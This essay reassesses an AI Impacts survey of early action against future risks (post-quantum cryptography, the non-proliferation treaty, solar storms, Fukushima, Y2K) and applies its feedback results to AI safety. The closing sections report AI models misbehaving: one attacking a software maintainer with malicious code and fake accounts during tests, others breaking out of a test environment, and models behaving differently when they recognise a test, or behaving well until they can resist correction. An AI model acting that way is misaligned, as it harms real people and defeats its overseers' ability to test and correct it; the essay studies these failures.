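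In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a large number. To factor 15, for example, his method takes another number, such as 7, and divides its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has a length of four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5, which gives the two primes. RSA keys commonly use numbers of 617 digits, for which no known method lets an ordinary computer find the length of the cycle in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could do it, because it can process many powers together and use interference to bring out the repeating pattern.

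Cryptographers held the first PQCrypto workshop in 2006, when quantum computers were tiny laboratory experiments. Douglas Stebila and Michele Mosca started Open Quantum Safe ten years later to give programmers free software for trying out quantum-resistant encryption. Mosca had recently estimated a 50% chance that a quantum computer would break RSA by 2031, which implies a lead time of about fifteen years. But the effort had official backing by then. The US National Security Agency had announced in 2015 that it planned to switch to resistant encryption, and in 2016 the standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit new schemes. The 2006 workshop, which Korzekwa could not score, therefore looks like the better candidate for a prescient action.

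Cryptographers can learn from their mistakes without waiting for a quantum computer, because they publish their schemes and colleagues try to break them. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition for digital signatures, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Both schemes dropped out before anyone had to rely on them.

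This feedback is very useful, but cryptographers can test a scheme only against the attacks they know, including quantum algorithms on paper, and not against an algorithm that nobody has invented yet.

NIST published its first three standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers in August 2024, and that November it proposed to disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA would take a quantum computer with 20 million qubits, its basic units, and in 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million. Anything that must stay secret for decades needs protection before such a machine exists, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later.

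### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Korzekwa rated the treaty second only to antibiotic resistance for further research, but he gives two different accounts of it. He says in his discussion of the promising cases that it seems to have required a complex prediction about technology and geopolitics. In his discussion of the questionable cases, he says that it, like the Iran deal, perhaps needed difficult negotiations but no complex prediction.

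The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did follow a forecast. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. But five countries had already tested a bomb when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the diplomats were trying to stop a spread that had already begun. Ireland had started campaigning for such an agreement in 1958, so its early diplomacy is a more promising subject than the treaty as a whole.

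It is hard to say how much of the gap between 20 and nine the treaty explains. Bombs are expensive, and some countries relied on American protection or gave up their programmes under American pressure. Kennedy's figure may also have been too high from the start.

The treaty's supporters also got feedback. India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries tightened their rules in response. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider inspection powers. Both failures were serious, but governments could still correct the system afterwards.

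### Geomagnetic storms

An eruption on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines, damaging transformers or shutting down a grid. The worst storm on record struck in 1859, before power grids existed. Korzekwa gave preparation for another such storm a composite score of 6.74 because catastrophic storms are decades or centuries apart and the precautions can be quite specific. He was unsure who had done what and when, and he noted that many scientists were already working on the problem.

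The main precautions for power grids came after a disaster. In March 1989 a solar storm blacked out Quebec within about 90 seconds, leaving six million people without electricity for around nine hours. The province's power company then strengthened its network. In 2013 American federal regulators ordered the industry to write standards for such storms.

In May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades caused no major blackout, though it disrupted the satellite navigation that farmers use to steer tractors. This is encouraging, but the storm was weaker than the one in 1859. Engineers can learn a lot from moderate storms without finding out whether their precautions would work in an extreme one. Preparing for an extreme storm is the part of this case that most resembles a prescient action, and also the part on which engineers have had the least feedback.

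### Panama disease

Nearly all exported bananas are Cavendish. Growers had switched to it by the 1960s because it resisted the strain of Panama disease that was killing its predecessor, the Gros Michel. The disease is caused by a soil fungus that blocks the plant's water vessels. A newer strain, Tropical Race 4, kills the Cavendish too.

Korzekwa gave this case a composite score of 6.12 and a suitability rating of 5. The early actions included slowing the spread of the fungus and searching for fungicides and replacement varieties. He acknowledged that this work offers plenty of feedback, but argued that for farmers on a continent the fungus has not reached, its arrival is a single event at an unknown future date.

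That fairly describes Latin America's position for many years. Breeders could meanwhile test plants in infected Asian soil, and the industry knew what had happened to the Gros Michel. But quarantine did not keep the fungus out, though it may have delayed it. Colombia confirmed the fungus in August 2019, eight months before Korzekwa published, and Peru followed in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023.

The search for resistant plants has gone better. Taiwanese researchers selected Cavendish variants that tolerate the disease. In 2024, after years of trials in infected fields, Australia approved a Cavendish with a resistance gene from a wild banana.

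## The cases set aside, and what the feedback result means for AI

Korzekwa set most of the remaining cases aside because people were reacting to an existing problem, the forecast was bad, the danger was permanent but unlikely in any one year, or the solution was easy.

### Why the other cases did not qualify

Clair Patterson was an American geochemist who worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, and in 1965 he argued that industry had raised the amount in people's bodies to roughly a hundred times the natural level. Much of it came from petrol, to which companies had been adding lead since the 1920s. Patterson was therefore fighting pollution that had begun forty years earlier, and the remedy was obvious once people accepted that the lead was harmful. AI Impacts gave the case a composite score of only 3.74, though Korzekwa concedes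 in a note that Patterson was prescient in expecting the problem to get worse. The missile gap, the English reforms and the Moscow–Washington hotline were set aside for the same reason. In each case people responded to a problem they already had, or thought they had, and the obstacles were mainly political.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not happen, partly because new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests in Asia. Korzekwa saw some similarity to AI risk, because Ehrlich was warning of a severe and novel threat and did not expect much feedback. But Ehrlich acted only five to ten years ahead, and Korzekwa thought the gap between the forecast and what happened would make the case harder to learn from.

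That is an odd reason to drop it. Korzekwa wrote at the start of the survey that if most past efforts had failed because people predicted the future badly, it might make sense to put more work into forecasting. *The Population Bomb* is that kind of failure. A survey that leaves out such cases can't show how often qualified people have made alarming predictions that turned out wrong, which someone who doubts the forecasts of AI catastrophe will want to know.

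Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami wrecked in 2011, is an example of a permanent danger that is unlikely to strike in any given year. In 2002 a government panel estimated a 20% chance that a major tsunami earthquake would strike somewhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast within 30 years, which is about 0.7% a year, or 7% a decade. A reasonable person could have expected the disaster to be more than a century away, which would score close to the maximum for lead time, even though it could have happened the next day.

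In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, used the panel's assessment to calculate that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site. The plant was ready for about six metres. Managers put off building new defences and asked a society of civil engineers to study the method. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura warned a government panel about an enormous tsunami that had struck the same coast in 869. On 11 March 2011 waves of about 14 metres flooded the backup power supply, and three reactors melted down.

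The warnings were good, but TEPCO did very little about them. It is hard to tell which action Korzekwa's score of 6.74 refers to. The Onagawa plant, further up the coast and closer to the earthquake, would have been a better choice. Its owner built it almost 15 metres above the sea after an engineer, Yanosuke Hirai, pressed for high ground decades before the disaster, and it shut down safely. However, Hirai could learn from the record of earlier tsunamis.

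The cases of Hurricane Katrina, Cold War civil defence and the Nordic Gene Bank also concern permanent dangers. Korzekwa noted that somebody needed seeds back from the gene bank's vault fairly soon after it opened. Either the risk was nearer than it seemed, or the vault is useful for more than distant catastrophes.

The year 2000 problem had an easy solution. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might take 2000 for 1900. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, published a warning in 1971, and hardly anyone acted on it. Most organisations made their repairs in the late 1990s, and the new year brought only minor failures. Programmers had a vast amount of code to check, but each repair was usually simple, and they could test it by setting a computer's clock forward. Bemer was right about the danger, but people were able to wait more than twenty years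 and still fix it. Korzekwa put the Swiss Redoubt and the Iran deal in the same group, though both took far more effort.

WIPP, the US repository for nuclear waste in the salt beds of New Mexico, scored 6.02, higher than Asilomar. Korzekwa does not discuss it, even though part of the project fits the idea of a prescient action unusually well. The waste has to stay isolated for 10,000 years, and in the early 1990s the planners asked experts to design markers to warn off people who might not understand any present-day language. Nobody alive today will find out whether such markers work. The people running the repository have had plenty of feedback on everything else, including from a drum that burst underground in 2014 and closed the site for almost three years.

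### How much feedback there was

The survey's main result is that cases scored low on feedback, averaging 3.8, where a high score means little feedback. No case scored above 7, according to AI Impacts. Even cases that Korzekwa had expected to lack feedback turned out to have some. Before Katrina, planners could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss could watch other countries' wars to see which equipment and tactics worked against their likely enemies.

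Korzekwa offers two readings of the feedback result. Feedback may be common, in which case people working on AI should expect to get it too, or AI may be a rare exception because people get only one chance to control it.

The surprises are decent evidence that feedback is common. If people preparing for a threat often underestimate how much they will be able to learn, people preparing for AI may be making the same mistake. However, hurricanes and wars recur, so people could study earlier ones, and there are no earlier AI takeovers to study. The sample is also biased towards cases that people remember, and a threat that gives early signs probably leaves more of a record than one that doesn't.

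The Swiss example is also weaker than it looks. The planners learned a lot about guns and fortifications from foreign wars, but no one invaded Switzerland, so they never found out whether the Redoubt would have held.

Korzekwa cites *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, an essay by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for the claim that AI is an exception. The essay argues this obliquely, but the reasoning is roughly that an AI system may at some point become capable enough to stop people from correcting it. If its goals are wrong by then, the developers don't get another try, so their methods have to work the first time anyone uses them on such a system. Practice on weaker systems may not be enough, because a weak system has no opportunity to take over, and a system with bad goals might behave well until it gets the chance.

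This argument depends on the danger arriving fairly abruptly. If AI systems first make serious but limited attempts to escape control, and fail, developers can learn from them. The argument also depends on whether weak and strong systems go wrong for the same reasons, which nobody knows. Even if the argument is right, it applies to only one event. Developers could get a great deal of feedback beforehand and still have no chance to practice for the event itself.

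That suggests a third possibility, that people often get feedback on parts of a problem but not on the decisive case. This fits the historical cases better than either of Korzekwa's possibilities. It was true of solar storms and quantum-safe encryption. At WIPP, engineers know how the drums behave but have no idea how well the markers will work.

A single rating for feedback hides this. A 4 could mean that people got a moderate amount of information about everything, which would be reassuring about AI, or that they got excellent information about everything except what mattered most, which would not.

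### AI safety work in 2020 and now

Korzekwa's 2020 description of work on AI risk matched nearly all of the survey's criteria, but much of it is now out of date.

| Criterion | AI safety work in 2020 | AI safety work in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Decades | Perhaps a year until AI can take over AI research |
| Feedback | Little | A lot on current models, none on the decisive case |
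| Complexity of prediction | High, because the systems did not exist | Lower for faults in current models, still high for AI that improves itself |
| Novelty | High | High, though some remedies come from ordinary computer security |
| Severity | Possibly catastrophic worldwide | The same |
| Scientific concern | Limited | Widespread among staff at the leading AI companies |
| Specificity | High | Mixed, since companies also need reliable products |

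Lead time has changed the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

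Lead time, though, has to be measured for each action rather than for a whole field. Work that MIRI did in 2013 against a danger it thought was decades away keeps its long lead time whatever happens next. A project that starts today has very little, and much current work deals with faults that models already have, so the survey's rules would exclude it as too late, as they did Clair Patterson's case. Treating all this work as one effort would repeat the mistake of combining Szilárd's early patent with his later and more successful secrecy campaign.

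Concern among scientists has grown as well. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress if necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of Anthropic. Concern is far more widespread than it was when Szilárd tried to interest Blackett in a chain reaction. Still, the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and agreeing that the danger is real does not mean endorsing a particular line of safety research.

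### What developers can learn from tests

Feedback is now plentiful. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of AI models when some of them took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). People can learn from limited failures like this one, and AISI responded by changing how it ran its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted the models' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its testing by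 October.

The developer also learned something, though not for the first time. Anthropic had reported other incidents of its own that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier publications. Like TEPCO's managers, who had had their calculation for three years, Anthropic had this feedback before the incidents, and it was not enough to prevent them.

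OpenAI collects feedback by running fixed tests, monitoring models during training and use, and having auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that each method has gaps. Some gaps may be widening, because AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Models often recognise a test, and sometimes behave differently because of it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made it do better or worse, depending on whether the explanation was correct. A test can therefore make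 a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use, which makes the error hard to correct for.

But a model's belief that a situation is artificial does not excuse what it does there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

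Developers therefore learn much less from a test when a model behaves well than when it attacks someone. An attack shows that something is wrong, but a model that behaves well may have guessed what the testers wanted. Developers will still have to rely on good behaviour in tests when deciding whether to trust a much more capable system.

Lifland and colleagues think that decision may come when a company lets AI systems that do research design their own successors. They also think companies are not on track to make such systems safe by then, and that using an unsafe system to improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position. Tests on today's models could expose many of the relevant faults beforehand, but they can't show how a system will behave once it actually has the power to resist correction. The feedback that has arrived since 2020 therefore doesn't refute the one-shot argument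 on this point.

### When people act, and whether it works

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), by Jia Yuan Loke, is a similar study of what makes people act against technological risks. Loke searched for cases in which scientists or companies had coordinated to protect the public with little government involvement. He reviewed 20 leads for an hour or two each and found six that resembled AI development and had enough information to study. The two most successful were the physicists' secrecy campaign of 1939–40 and Asilomar.

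Loke found that action was more likely when the risk was salient and respected scientists supported action. It also helped if the field was small, if journals or large customers applied pressure, and if governments seemed ready to step in. Efforts in nanotechnology, where no alarming event had made the danger vivid, did not succeed. Loke is cautious about these findings because there were only six cases, many from biotechnology, and the factors are hard to separate.

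Loke mainly suggested connecting distant AI risks to present problems such as privacy and biased algorithms. A reader replied that the cases show how plausible and vivid a risk seems matters, but not that connecting it to present problems is the best way to make it seem so. Nuclear weapons and engineered germs are dramatic dangers, so the same evidence might favour talking about the extreme AI risks directly. The reader is right that the cases don't settle which approach is better.

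The events of July 2026 fit Loke's account fairly well. A week before the employees published their statement, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many respected scientists then signed the statement. The timing doesn't prove that the breach caused the statement, and one researcher told Nolan that many things had contributed to general unease. The employees were also asking a government for help, which isn't self-governance in Loke's sense.

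Loke's findings may also explain why the survey failed to find clear examples. A case scores highly as a prescient action when the threat is far off and few scientists are worried, and Loke found that people are least likely to organise under those conditions. Clear examples may be scarce mainly because hardly anyone tries. Six cases are weak evidence for this, but it is one of the two answers the survey was meant to distinguish between.

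The survey's scores leave out whether an effort succeeded, so they can't show whether early action tends to work. For example, Korzekwa's ranking puts Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, a point above the year 2000 problem, which people fixed in time. To find out whether early action tends to work, someone would have to record how each effort turned out and estimate what would have happened without it.
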